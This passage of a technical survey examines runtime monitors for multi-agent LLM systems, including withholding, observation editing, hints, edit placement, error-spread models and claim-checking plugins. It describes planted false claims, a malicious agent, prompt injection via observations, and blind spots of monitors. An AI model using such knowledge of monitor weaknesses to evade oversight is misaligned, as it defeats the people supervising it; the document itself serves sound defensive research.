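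Some agents don't improve their responses even with good feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents models that fail to incorporate external feedback and rules out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly. An editor can replace the text when an agent fails to correct it. A monitor that can only send responses back must eventually release a faulty one or withhold it, although a developer could let it pass the last attempt to an editor first.

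### When withholding helps

Withholding makes sense if the recipient would do better with no message than with a wrong one. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) provides evidence that this can happen, from experiments that kept the recipient's own evidence fixed and changed only the message it received from an earlier agent. With the message, recipients abandoned up to 32% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, even though they had enough evidence to answer correctly. In 94% of the cases examined, they switched to the earlier agent's wrong answer. Detecting and removing wrong messages recovered part of the loss.

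These recipients could answer without the message. Agents in the mathematics teams often could too, since several work on the same problem and any of them may find the answer. But the later agents in the coder's chain have nothing to work on without `overdrawn`. A missing message can also change which agent speaks next in workflows that choose the speaker from the conversation.

How often the monitor withholds a message depends largely on its rule. In the February version, where one violation was enough, it rejected more than 60% of messages on the AIME problems. Under the 60% rule, the rejection rate on OlymMATH Hard was about 6.3%. Both figures come from difficult problems that the agents usually got wrong, so a high rate does not prove that the judge rejected the right messages. Wang and colleagues propose using the rate to measure task difficulty, but a judge that objects to everything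 would also produce a high rate.

### Starting again

Frequent withholding makes restarts more likely. Suppose a run has six messages, the monitor withholds each with a probability of 60%, and the system restarts if fewer than two survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of a restart is

0.6⁶ + 6 × 0.4 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 23%

At a withholding rate of 6.3%, a restart would almost never happen. The threshold of two is only an illustration, because the published settings for the revised version do not include a value for γ.

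A restart gives the team a second attempt, which can help even without a monitor, as the control runs in *MASIF* showed. The revised version of *AgentDropoutV2* runs the second attempt without the monitor, so corrected messages can't explain any success in that attempt. The paper does not report the number of restarts. A fair comparison would allow the unmonitored team to restart equally often.

Starting from the beginning also throws away the messages that passed. Frameworks such as LangGraph can save checkpoints during a run, and *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, explains that developers can resume from an earlier state or branch off from it. A monitor could go back to the last message it approved and continue from there, which would avoid repeating good work. But this depends on its approvals being correct, and in the square-root example the 60% rule would have approved 21.

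## Correcting an agent through what it reads next

A monitor can also change the observation that follows an agent's response, leaving the response itself unchanged. An agent with tools repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, reads the result and uses it to choose the next action. If the agent takes action *a*ₜ at step *t* and the tool returns observation *o*ₜ, the monitor substitutes *o*′ₜ, which the agent reads before choosing *a*ₜ₊₁.

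Suppose the coder tests `overdrawn([10, -25])` before sending its function to the reviewer, and gets `False`. A monitor could add a line to this output that gives the correct result and explains it. The coder then has a reason to correct line 6 itself. Like a post-edit, this method can't undo an action. The agent may also ignore the added line.

SupervisorAgent, a monitor built by Lin and colleagues, corrects agents mainly by changing the observations they read. Lin and colleagues tested it mostly on Smolagent, a lightweight framework in which a manager agent can hand work to others, such as a search agent. The monitor's code runs after every step and receives the agent's reasoning, tool calls, observation and any error. The manager also receives the search agent's report as an observation, so replacing that report has the same effect as a post-edit.

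### A filter without a language model

SupervisorAgent's filter tests each step for four conditions in a fixed order and acts on the first one that applies:

1. The observation contains another agent's final report.
2. The step produced an explicit error, such as a failed tool call. The filter skips known minor failures that the agent can handle.
3. The agent may be working inefficiently. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, this applies at every eighth step and whenever the last five tool calls are identical.
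4. The observation is longer than 3,000 characters.

If none applies, the filter passes the step without calling the supervisor. Because of the order, when a long web page arrives at the eighth step, the filter treats that step as possible inefficiency. The supervisor cannot replace an observation in that case, so the agent reads the whole page.

These conditions would not catch the `False` in the coder's test, because it is a short result from code that ran without an error. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may miss a strong model's subtle logic errors.

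### What the supervisor receives and may do

When the filter fires, it calls a language model, the supervisor. The supervisor normally receives the agent's name, the overall task, the agent's part of it, its recent actions and a summary of the latest step. If the filter flags possible inefficiency, the supervisor also receives a record of what all the agents have done. If an observation is too long, the supervisor receives only its text, with instructions to assume nothing about the task and to keep anything that could be useful for any task.

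It has four possible actions. It can approve the step, add a hint to the end of the observation, replace the observation, or run a verification, in which a separate agent with its own tools checks a question and the monitor adds the findings to the observation. The situation determines which actions it may use:

| Situation | Approve | Add a hint | Replace | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
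| Possible inefficiency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Overlong observation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Another agent's report | No | No | Yes | No |

The supervisor must intervene after an error, even if the agent could have fixed the problem from the error message. It should be more restrained when an agent may only be inefficient. The supervisor is prompted to compare the effort of letting the agent finish with the effort of starting on a new path. In the prompt's example, an agent on page 10 of a 13-page table should continue. The supervisor can give at most two hints per sub-task, so it cannot keep sending hints to an agent that doesn't respond to them.

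One GAIA question shows a photograph of dogs in harnesses and asks which meat appears in a story posted on the harness manufacturer's website on 8 December 2022. Without the supervisor, the agents settled on the wrong manufacturer, scrolled through its pages, tried archives and social media, and gave up. In the supervised run, an agent was scrolling through an 82-page blog when the supervisor told it to search for the story by date. The search agent found the story, and the supervisor cut that agent's report to 3% of its length, keeping the answer, bacon. But the supervised agent was already on the right manufacturer's website when the hint arrived, so the hint explains only part of the difference between the runs.

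### Results on GAIA

With GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as both agents and supervisor, accuracy on GAIA was 50.91% (84 of 165 questions) both with and without supervision. The supervised team solved two more of the hardest questions and two fewer of medium difficulty. Average token use fell by 29.68% with supervision, from about 528,000 per question to 371,000. The lower figure includes about 57,000 tokens used by the supervisor. Across three sets of runs, the supervisor used an average of 15.45% of the tokens.

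The saving was 16.62% when Lin and colleagues allowed two attempts per question and 26.45% when they allowed three. Smolagent also uses a lot of tokens to begin with. AWorld, a framework that relies more on external tools, scored 60% with about 128,000 tokens per question, roughly a third of what the supervised Smolagent team used.

Supervision raised the average time per question from 234 seconds to 321. On the hardest questions, the average rose by about 150 seconds.

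### What each part contributes

Lin and colleagues also switched off one part of the supervisor at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Token saving | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 50.91% | – | 234 s |
| Full supervisor | 50.91% | 29.68% | 321 s |
| Without error correction | 47.88% | 32.88% | 281 s |
| Without hints for inefficiency | 48.48% | 31.10% | 272 s |
| Without cleaning of observations | 49.70% | 15.96% | 236 s |

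Cleaning, which replaces long observations with shorter ones, accounts for almost half of the token saving. It also slows the team down, probably because the supervisor has to write out all the text it keeps. Without cleaning, the supervised team took about as long as the unsupervised one.

Removing error correction lowered the score by only five questions out of 165, and removing hints lowered it by four. These drops could be chance, so they are weak evidence for Lin and colleagues' conclusion that both parts are necessary for accuracy. All three partial versions of the supervisor also scored below the team with no supervisor, which would be odd if every part helped.

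Cleaning saves tokens because an agent typically rereads its history at every step. Suppose an observation has *L* tokens, the supervisor shortens it to *cL*, and the agent makes *k* more model calls. The supervisor reads *L* tokens and writes *cL*, while the agent avoids rereading (1 − *c*)*L* tokens on each call. Leaving aside the supervisor's instructions, cleaning saves tokens if

*k* > (1 + *c*) / (1 − *c*)

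Cleaning starts to save tokens on the fourth call if it halves an observation, but takes 20 calls if it removes only a tenth. It therefore saves less on short tasks and on observations that are already mostly useful.

### Other tasks and frameworks

On five other benchmarks, Lin and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-32B for both the agents and the supervisor. Token use fell on all five, by 5.60% to 23.74%. Scores rose on two sets of mathematics problems and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The largest gain, 6.67 points on the mathematics set AIME, represents only two more problems out of 30. Accuracy fell from 85.68% to 84.43% on MBPP, another set of programming problems, and the score fell from 81.08 to 79.80 on DROP, which tests reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues attribute such losses to excessive compression. MBPP and DROP also had two of the smallest token savings,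 so supervision brought little benefit there to offset the lower scores.

To test the supervisor on other frameworks, they used only 30 GAIA questions, the ten with the highest token use at each of three difficulty levels:

| Team | Questions solved | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Smolagent | 12 | 1,446,526 |
| Smolagent with supervisor | 14 | 721,332 |
| AWorld | 7 | 155,239 |
| AWorld with its own Guard | 9 | 353,738 |
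| AWorld with supervisor | 11 | 224,480 |
| OAgents | 14 | 530,939 |
| OAgents with supervisor | 14 | 321,957 |

The token savings on these questions are a poor guide to savings on ordinary workloads, where fewer runs waste so many tokens. If Lin and colleagues chose the questions for their high token use in the unsupervised Smolagent run, rerunning them without a supervisor would probably also use fewer tokens, because some of the original runs were long by chance.

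For AWorld, they report that the supervisor reduced token use by 36.54% compared with AWorld and its Guard, an agent that checks facts at key steps. Compared with AWorld alone, the supervisor increased token use by 45%. They also rewrote AWorld's system prompt to require the agent to call the supervisor at certain stages. That version is invasive by the definition used here, and it depends on the agent following the instruction.

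Smolagent answered 14 of the same 30 questions correctly when cleaning started at a length of 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 characters, and 13 when it started at 7,000. At these four thresholds, average token use was 561,000, 721,000, 663,000 and 730,000 respectively. Token use should rise steadily with the threshold, so the dip at 5,000 suggests considerable variation between runs.

### What makes a hint useful

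Hints can improve accuracy more clearly when a stronger model writes them. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* compares several kinds of hints on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software issues. DeepSeek-V3 resolved 21.76% of the Python issues alone and 25.00% when fixed rules triggered ready-made advice. With advice from the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex every five steps, it resolved 28.79%. When that model's advice came only after a rule detected a problem, the rate rose to 34.09%. The four setups ranked in the same order for two other agents. Hints don't explain the whole gain, because this monitor also blocks some actions, such as submitting a fix without testing it.

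The adviser suggests only the next step, and a wrong hint about one step is easier to abandon than a wrong plan. When GPT-5.2-Codex instead reviewed a finished run and wrote a complete new plan, DeepSeek-V3's rate fell to 18.79%. In one case with another agent, such a plan named a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it.

The monitor in *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) chooses between two kinds of intervention. If an agent is on track or makes a minor mistake, the monitor lets its step run and adds advice afterwards. If the agent is stuck, the monitor discards the proposed step before it runs and asks for another. On 300 software issues, one monitored agent resolved 76 more than it did alone. With the rule-based monitor from the previous comparison, the same agent failed on 152 issues, and in 35 of those runs no rule fired. The errors were in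 the agent's reasoning, such as choosing the wrong part of the code to repair. SupervisorAgent's filter has a similar weakness, although its check every few steps gives the supervisor some chance to notice such errors.

### When apparent noise is useful

Lin and colleagues found that removing apparent noise, such as the structure of a web page or marks showing where a text was cut off, could hurt agents that relied on it. If a tool returns the first part of a table with a truncation mark, the mark shows the agent that it needs to request the rest. If cleaning removes the mark, the agent may treat the partial table as complete and report the wrong total. A number may also be meaningless without the heading above it.

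The cleaning prompt guards against some of this by telling the supervisor to keep the headings, lists and all visible text in a web page's HTML code, along with the lines that give the page's address and the agent's position on it. But it also tells the supervisor to remove `id` attributes, which label individual page elements. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use such labels to specify what to click or fill in. Without those labels, such an agent could read the page but not operate it.

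Their experiments also show that the right amount of cleaning depends on the model. They gave agents either a page's full HTML or a compact list, mainly of the elements a user can interact with, and measured success on 330 workplace tasks:

| Model | Compact list | Full HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |
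| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 3.6% |

The full HTML took about eight times as many tokens. Enomoto and colleagues suggest that stronger models used the HTML's layout information to avoid clicking on elements hidden behind others, while weaker models more often referred to elements that didn't exist. A compact list differs from a page cleaned by a language model, but the results suggest that a monitor should clean less for a strong agent if accuracy matters more than cost. *LineRetriever* (2025), which uses a language model to select the relevant lines of a page, likewise reports that success improved when some of the page's structure was restored.

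A developer can test a cleaning method without running the agent each time. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) identify the smallest set of page elements whose removal makes a task fail. They then measure how often a cleaning method keeps the whole set, which correlates strongly with the agent's success. A pruning program they optimised on such sets made each step 2.2 times faster on one benchmark but kept only 84% of the original success rate. On another, steps were 3.1 times faster and the program kept 89%.

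### What the agent is not told

When SupervisorAgent replaces an observation, it starts the new version with a "Supervisor's Note" telling the agent about the change. The original is gone from the agent's history, so the agent cannot see exactly what is missing. Requesting the page again may not help, because it is still too long and the filter will normally send it for cleaning again. Repeated requests could also lead the filter to flag the agent for inefficiency.

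This matters most when a task depends on the exact text. The supervisor's instructions for plain text are to shorten sentences and remove filler, so an agent could correctly quote a sentence or count a word's occurrences in the replacement and still give the wrong answer. In OAgents, some observations exceeded 200,000 characters, and Lin and colleagues warn that the supervisor could omit or invent details when compressing them. The agent couldn't tell an invented detail from one on the page. If it reported that detail to the manager, the manager might never see the note.

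Hints leave the original text in place, but SupervisorAgent adds them to the same observation as the tool's output. An agent trained to ignore instructions in web pages, a common defence against attacks, might ignore the hint too. Telling the agent to obey instructions at the end of an observation would let an attacker insert their own there. Wang, Ye and colleagues instead add advice as a separate user message, which keeps it apart from the evidence.

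A monitor could handle replacements more openly by saving the original observation, stating how much it removed and giving the agent a tool to read the missing parts. The agent would then use extra tokens only when it needed the full text. The filter would have to exempt that tool, or it would send the recovered text for cleaning again.

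## Where in the workflow to place the edits

A mistake does more damage in some multi-agent systems than in others, so a monitor that cannot check every message needs to be placed carefully. Huang and colleagues planted errors in one agent at a time in six systems, two for each of three structures. The systems worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and text evaluation, all scored from 0 to 100.

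| Structure | Message flow | Systems | Average loss from one faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A → (B ↔ C) | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 points |
| Flat | A ↔ B ↔ C | Camel, SPP | 10.5 points |
| Linear | A → B → C | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 points |

The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of planting errors. The sizes of the losses are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams.

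Much of the difference probably comes from duplicated work. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them, so the judge can choose a sound answer over a faulty one. In Self-collaboration, only one agent writes the code. An editor is therefore more useful for an agent whose work nobody duplicates than for one of several agents answering the same question. The mix of tasks may also explain some of the difference, since one linear and one flat system did only programming, where errors lowered performance the most (22.6 points on average).

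Errors in agents that assign work did slightly more harm than errors in agents that carry it out. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of the programming problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. Camel solved 25.3% with a faulty instruction-giver and 29.3% with a faulty instruction-follower. The gaps are only seven or eight problems out of 164. Failed attempts in Camel averaged 11.57 rounds and successful ones 8.89, so longer conversations did not make up for the errors.

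### A model of how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a false claim with the mathematics of epidemics. Their model has four ingredients:

- *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* relies on the false claim in round *t*.
- β is the probability that an agent relying on the claim passes it on to a given reader in one round.
- δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim between one round and the next, whether it corrects the claim or just forgets it.
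- *A* is the connection matrix, a table with a row and a column for each agent. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 if it does not.

The probability for the next round is

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers an agent that already has the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that picks it up. The product over all the other agents is the chance that none of them passes the claim on, so 1 minus the product is the chance that at least one does.

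While all the probabilities are small, the claim's reach grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. Here ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of the matrix, its largest eigenvalue in absolute size, which measures how strongly the connections multiply a claim that keeps circulating. The claim spreads at first if

βρ(*A*) > δ

In a team of *n* agents that all read one another, ρ(*A*) is *n* − 1. In a star, where *k* workers exchange messages only with a central agent, it is √*k*.

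The condition also shows how much a monitor would have to stop, as in this example, which is not from the paper. Take four fully connected agents, with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Then ρ(*A*) is 3 and βρ(*A*) is 1.11, far above δ, so the claim's reach roughly doubles each round. To prevent early growth, edits must stop at least this share of transmissions:

1 − δ / (βρ(*A*)) = 1 − 0.025 / 1.11 ≈ 98%

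An editor that recognises 80% of faulty messages could not achieve this even if it read every message.

The 98% depends heavily on δ, however. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from 20 trials with five fully connected agents, using a random codeword in place of an error. An agent has no reason to correct a meaningless codeword, so δ may be higher for a real mistake. In a later test with false claims and four AutoGen agents, they estimated β at 0.26 and δ at 0.10, which lowers the required share to 87%. Their logs of attacks on AutoGen gave a δ of only 0.002, which raises it to 99.8%. The formula also assumes that few agents have the claim, but one agent is a quarter of a four-agent team.

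A monitor can still help without reaching the threshold, because most runs are short. In the AutoGen test, the strictest version of a monitor built by Xie and colleagues cut β from 0.26 to 0.05. That leaves βρ(*A*) at 0.15, still above an estimated δ of zero, so the claim should keep spreading. But its reach doubles about every five rounds, compared with less than every round and a half without the monitor. By the end of the runs, 8% of agents relied on the claim, compared with 76% without the monitor.

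### Chains without feedback

In a workflow without loops, such as the one-way chain coder → reviewer → tester, ρ(*A*) is zero. No message returns to an earlier agent, so errors cannot circulate and multiply. The condition βρ(*A*) > δ then fails for every positive δ, which seems to suggest that errors in a chain are harmless.

An error needs to travel down a chain of agents only once to reach the user. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 for a one-way chain of five agents. If each agent speaks once and β is the same for every handoff, an error in the coder's function reaches the tester, two handoffs later, with probability 0.92², or about 85%. In their experiments with real frameworks, an outdated notice planted in the first agent's instructions reached 89.2% of agents in a LangChain chain and all agents in a MetaGPT chain, even though both chains included a reviewer.

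Xie and colleagues define the chain as one-way but do not discuss how this affects their condition. They report how far a monitor moves a team relative to the threshold only for a star and a fully connected team. The full equation describes chains well, and fits the five-agent chain about as closely as it fits any other structure. The problem is with the shortcut, which they call a heuristic for early analysis.

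For a chain, it is more useful to multiply the chances that an error passes each handoff. If a coder's work goes to a reviewer and then a tester, an editor that stops 80% of errors at one handoff cuts by 80% the chance that the coder's error reaches the tester, whether it sits before or after the reviewer. Placing it before the reviewer also means fewer errors reach the reviewer. This assumes the editor works equally well in both places, which it often does not.

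### Checking claims instead of whole messages

The monitor built by Xie and colleagues is a plugin that sits between agents and leaves the connections alone. It differs from the editors described so far in treating a message as a set of separate claims:

1. Split. GPT-4o-mini breaks the message into short statements that the monitor can check one at a time.
2. Screen. A small language model compares each claim with a record of claims that the monitor has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record is green, one that contradicts it is red, and anything else is yellow.
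3. Verify. Depending on the mode, the monitor looks up evidence for yellow claims and asks GPT-4o-mini for a verdict. Speed mode skips this step and passes yellow claims on with a warning. Balanced mode verifies only those from influential agents, such as summarisers and decision-makers, and Strict mode verifies them all.
4. Release or return. If any claim is red, the monitor holds the message and returns it to its author with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failures, it removes the red claims and releases the rest.

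Suppose the reviewer writes that the loop adds up the amounts correctly, that `overdrawn` returns `True` when the balance falls below zero, and that one variable needs a clearer name. If the record already contains a test in which `overdrawn([10, -25])` returned `False`, that test contradicts the second claim. If the reviewer doesn't correct the claim, the monitor can remove it and keep the other two, whereas *AgentDropoutV2* would withhold the whole message. The method suits reports better than code, because a line such as `return False` has to be translated into a statement about the world before the monitor can check it.

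The record, which Xie and colleagues call a lineage graph, also stores where each claim came from and which claims it supports or contradicts. This lets an engineer trace an error back to its source after a run. But if a false claim gets into the confirmed part, it will count as evidence against true ones. In a test on hand-labelled claims, 80% of those the small model marked green really followed from the evidence. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 52 claims, in which case the model would have marked only five green and been right about four.

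### How much the plugin stops and what it costs

To test the plugin, Xie and colleagues inserted one false claim into each run, using teams built with MetaGPT (a chain), AutoGen (fully connected) and LangGraph (a star). They stated the claim plainly, presented it as company policy, or disguised it as an urgent security fix. A run counts as infected if the claim appears in the final product. The infection control rate is the share of runs that are uninfected, and safe completion is the share that are uninfected and produce something usable.

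| Method | Infection control | Safe completion | Tokens per safe run | Seconds per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Plugin, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Plugin, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Plugin, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, a check on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard on which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

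Speed, the plugin's weakest mode, prevented infection in an average of 89% of runs, which is the basis for the abstract's claim of at least 89% across modes. Some settings fell below that average. When the false claim was disguised as company policy, Speed protected only 58.3% of LangGraph runs. The average also includes the plainly stated claims, most of which failed even without protection. Against the two disguised kinds, Speed protected 86% of runs, compared with about 2% for the same teams without any defence.

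AGrail replaces an unsafe message with a placeholder, which keeps the false claim out but leaves later agents without the rest of the content. The gap between AGrail's two percentages shows the effect of this loss, though part of the gap may arise because the plugin requests rewrites and AGrail does not. In a separate test, the plugin's infection control fell to 40% without splitting, 14% without screening and verification, and 3% without holding messages back. The 40% has a standard deviation of 49 points, as does any yes-or-no outcome with a 40% rate, but Xie and colleagues describe the result as highly variable for that reason.

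Unprotected runs in that test averaged 7,365 tokens and 41 seconds. A safe run takes about three times as many tokens in Speed mode and almost eight times as many in Strict mode.

These results concern planted claims, and a run can avoid one and still give a wrong answer. The verifier also relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built, and a monitor on an ordinary workflow may have nothing comparable.

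### Editing at hubs

In a star topology, almost everything passes through a central hub agent. Xie and colleagues planted the same error in either the hub or a worker and compared how far it spread. From the hub, it spread to 100% of both a CrewAI team and a LangGraph team, compared with 15.9% of the CrewAI team and 9.7% of the LangGraph team from a worker.

Their model predicts that in a star with three workers, an error that starts at the hub grows only √3, or about 1.7, times as strongly as one that starts at a worker, but the measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. The model treats every connection alike, so it leaves out a real supervisor's choices about which worker acts next and what to do with the result.

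The plugin's Balanced mode offers a direct test of checking hubs, since it verifies uncertain claims only from influential agents. These are the results when the false claim posed as company policy, with tokens per safe run in brackets:

| Team | Speed | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (star) | 58.3% (14,400) | 85.8% (38,300) | 85.0% (37,900) |
| MetaGPT (chain) | 85.0% (16,000) | 88.3% (23,200) | 95.0% (49,600) |
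| AutoGen (fully connected) | 96.7% (30,000) | 95.0% (30,100) | 100.0% (77,800) |

In the star, checking only the hub protected as many runs as checking everyone but used as many tokens, presumably because most uncertain claims came from the hub. In the fully connected team, Balanced used about as many tokens as Speed and protected about as many runs, so it seems to have found almost no hubs to check. The chain was the only layout where hub checks saved tokens and kept some of the benefit.

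### Editing at the source or at the end

An error is easiest to recognise before other agents build on it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe a company whose cost of sales was $63.1 billion. A researcher agent reports $71.2 billion, an analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from it, and a writer attributes the rise to supply problems. A reviewer without the source documents approves the report because it is internally consistent. An editor at the end of the workflow would have to correct the figure, the percentage and the explanation.

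They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output in a chain like this one. GPT-4o, working without the correct figures, detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that matched numbers against reference data went from 91.9% to 67.1%. In another experiment, they compared three arrangements of such a program:

| Where the program checks | Errors left in the final report | Quality of the report (1–5) |
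|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 4.16 |
| At the end only | 58.4% | 4.44 |
| After every agent except the last | 16.2% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method. But the check at the end could only detect errors, while the earlier ones passed corrections to the next agent, so the experiment tests the effect of correction as much as the effect of timing. An editor at the end might have fixed many of the errors that the program could still detect there.

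The first check found 75.4% of the errors and the last found 10.7%, which Singh and Pawar take as a reason to leave out the last one when money is short. However, only 24.6% of the errors were left when the last check ran, so it found more than 40% of those. Every error also started with the first agent, which favours an early check, but a check on the researcher cannot catch a mistake that the writer makes later.

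The lower quality score came mostly from incomplete repairs. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent dropped the wrong number but didn't use the correction, so the number was missing from the report. An editor that puts the right number directly into the message would avoid this.

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at every position in more than 100 different workflows and ranked the positions differently. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by those in the first step. Later agents often corrected faults in the middle steps, but no later agent could correct faults in the last one. Steps that combine many inputs were also more vulnerable, while the number of agents reading a step's output made little difference. When a developer can run only a few checks, *Sherlock* therefore prioritizes the last step, then the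 first, then those with the most inputs.

Ro and colleagues measured where a new fault does the most harm, while Singh and Pawar measured where an existing error is easiest to find. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason to act early: later agents often accept a single decisive error, which then makes the whole run fail.

### Editing after one agent in AgentMonitor

Chan and colleagues tested position directly in the team with a malicious agent, using the weaker of their two editors, the uncensored u8B. They placed the editor after every agent or after just one. Each cell gives the harmlessness score and then the helpfulness score, compared with u8B working alone:

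| Position of the editor | BeaverTails | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −0.25 / −0.41 | −0.03 / −0.18 | −0.04 / −0.28 |
| After every agent | −0.08 / −0.46 | 0.15 / −0.17 | 0.09 / −0.25 |
| After the harmless agent | −0.29 / −0.45 | −0.10 / −0.16 | 0.08 / −0.28 |
| After the helpful agent | −0.27 / −0.42 | 0.00 / −0.14 | 0.00 / −0.28 |
| After the malicious agent | −0.26 / −0.44 | 0.02 / −0.19 | −0.26 / −0.44 |
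| After the summariser | −0.02 / −0.38 | 0.18 / −0.13 | 0.05 / −0.18 |

The paper marks the four single-agent rows with icons instead of names. The last row appears to be the summariser, because it fits the statement that editing only after the summariser sometimes gives better results than editing everywhere. The other three names are likely but less certain, because they follow the order of agents in a related table's caption.

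The row for the malicious agent also appears to contain a copying error. Its MaliciousInstruct scores match its BeaverTails scores exactly, both here and in the comparisons with two other models. Six identical numbers are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so only the first two columns are usable evidence on editing the malicious agent.

In those columns, editing only after the malicious agent barely changed harmlessness. Editing only after the summariser used one edit instead of four, and gave safer responses than editing everywhere on two of the three prompt sets and more helpful responses on all three. The differences are small given only 100 prompts per set, but they do not support Chan and colleagues' conclusion that the results show the value of monitoring every agent.

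The test favours editing at the summariser's position, because the judge scored only the final response, which is the text the editor there worked on. It provides little evidence about source editing with a more capable editor than u8B. An edit at the end also comes too late to prevent anything an earlier agent has done with a tool.

### Editing everywhere

Checking every message covers errors wherever they start, but repeated checks add less protection than independent ones would, because the editor can miss the same errors each time. Suppose an editor misses 20% of errors. If its misses were independent, three checks would miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if it can never recognise 15% of errors and misses the other 5% only by chance, three checks will still miss about 15%.

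In the financial reports, the three checks individually found 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Together they found 76.9%, barely more than the first did alone, whereas independent checks with the same rates would have found 89%. In the LangGraph team, the plugin protected 76.7% of runs from the fake security fix in each of its three modes, although Strict used more than twice as many tokens as Speed. The extra checks used the same model and knowledge base as the others, so they may have missed the same claims.

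A shared tool can cause the same problem. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models the choice between a test that uses the agents' tools and an independent reviewer that requires more resources. The test works well until the shared tool degrades, and then it fails along with the agents it is supposed to check.

Checking everywhere in the workflow is also expensive. Ro and colleagues found that verifying a single output could multiply its cost by up to 53 and its time by up to 29. Most methods left the output unchanged in most instruction, coding and mathematics tasks. Extra checks sometimes lowered accuracy by introducing conflicting judgments.

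In the coder's chain, a single check belongs right after the coder, because only the coder writes the function, and the reviewer and tester both depend on it. A second check would help most at the end, where it could catch mistakes by the reviewer or tester. It should use a different model and compare the finished work with the user's original request, since rerunning the first check would miss mostly the same errors.

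## What the workflow keeps and what an edit changes

A claim that a monitor leaves a workflow intact can mean four different things. The monitor may preserve:

- the code, including the agents' prompts and model weights
- the connections, which determine who can send messages to whom
- the order in which agents act
- the content of messages that were already good.

A non-invasive monitor by definition leaves the code and connections unchanged, and an engineer can confirm this by comparing the program before and after the monitor is added. The connections remain even if the monitor withholds messages, as AgentDropoutV2 does, although nothing passes along them in that turn. Order and content depend on what the monitor does during a run, so an engineer cannot check them by comparing programs.

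### One edit can change who speaks next

In the coder's chain, the reviewer always follows the coder, so an edit cannot change the order. Many group chats have no fixed order. Suppose the coder, reviewer and tester share one chat, and a manager model reads the conversation after each message to pick the next speaker:

next speaker = *f*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₜ)

The coder posts the faulty `overdrawn` with a note that line 6 may be wrong and a request for someone to check it. Without a monitor, the manager picks the reviewer. With a monitor, the editor corrects line 6 and deletes the request, which no longer seems necessary. The manager then receives a finished function with no open question and picks the tester. The rule *f*, the prompts and the connections are unchanged, but the reviewer has lost its turn. If the reviewer would also have found that the function crashes when an amount arrives as text,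 that fault stays in the code.

An edit can also change when a chat ends. If the chat stops when a response contains an agreed word such as "DONE", an editor that removes the word as clutter keeps the chat going, and one that adds it ends the chat early.

A developer can reduce these effects by having the editor change only the faulty lines and keep requests to other agents intact. The manager could also read the original message while the other agents read the edited one. That would preserve the order of turns, but the reviewer would sometimes get a turn to check a line that is already right.

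### Soundness and transparency

Runtime enforcement, the study of which rules a monitor can impose on a running program, long predates language-model agents. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a run breaks at a definite moment and cannot repair afterwards, such as "never send a message after reading a secret file".

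Other rules allow a run to recover. Suppose a user must never end up with a function but no tests. When the function is ready, the run does not yet comply, but it will if the tests follow. Halting then would end a run that might have complied, while releasing the function risks leaving the user without tests.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can handle such rules. These monitors can halt a program, suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. In this case, the monitor would suppress the function and insert it again once the tests arrived, so the user would get both or neither. A post-edit likewise suppresses the coder's message and inserts the editor's version.

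Researchers judge such monitors by two conditions. Let σ be the sequence of actions a program attempts, *M*(σ) the sequence the monitor releases, and *P* the policy.

- Soundness: *M*(σ) satisfies *P* for every σ.
- Transparency: if σ already satisfies *P*, then *M*(σ) ≅ σ.

The symbol ≅ means "equivalent to", in a sense that has to be chosen for each application.

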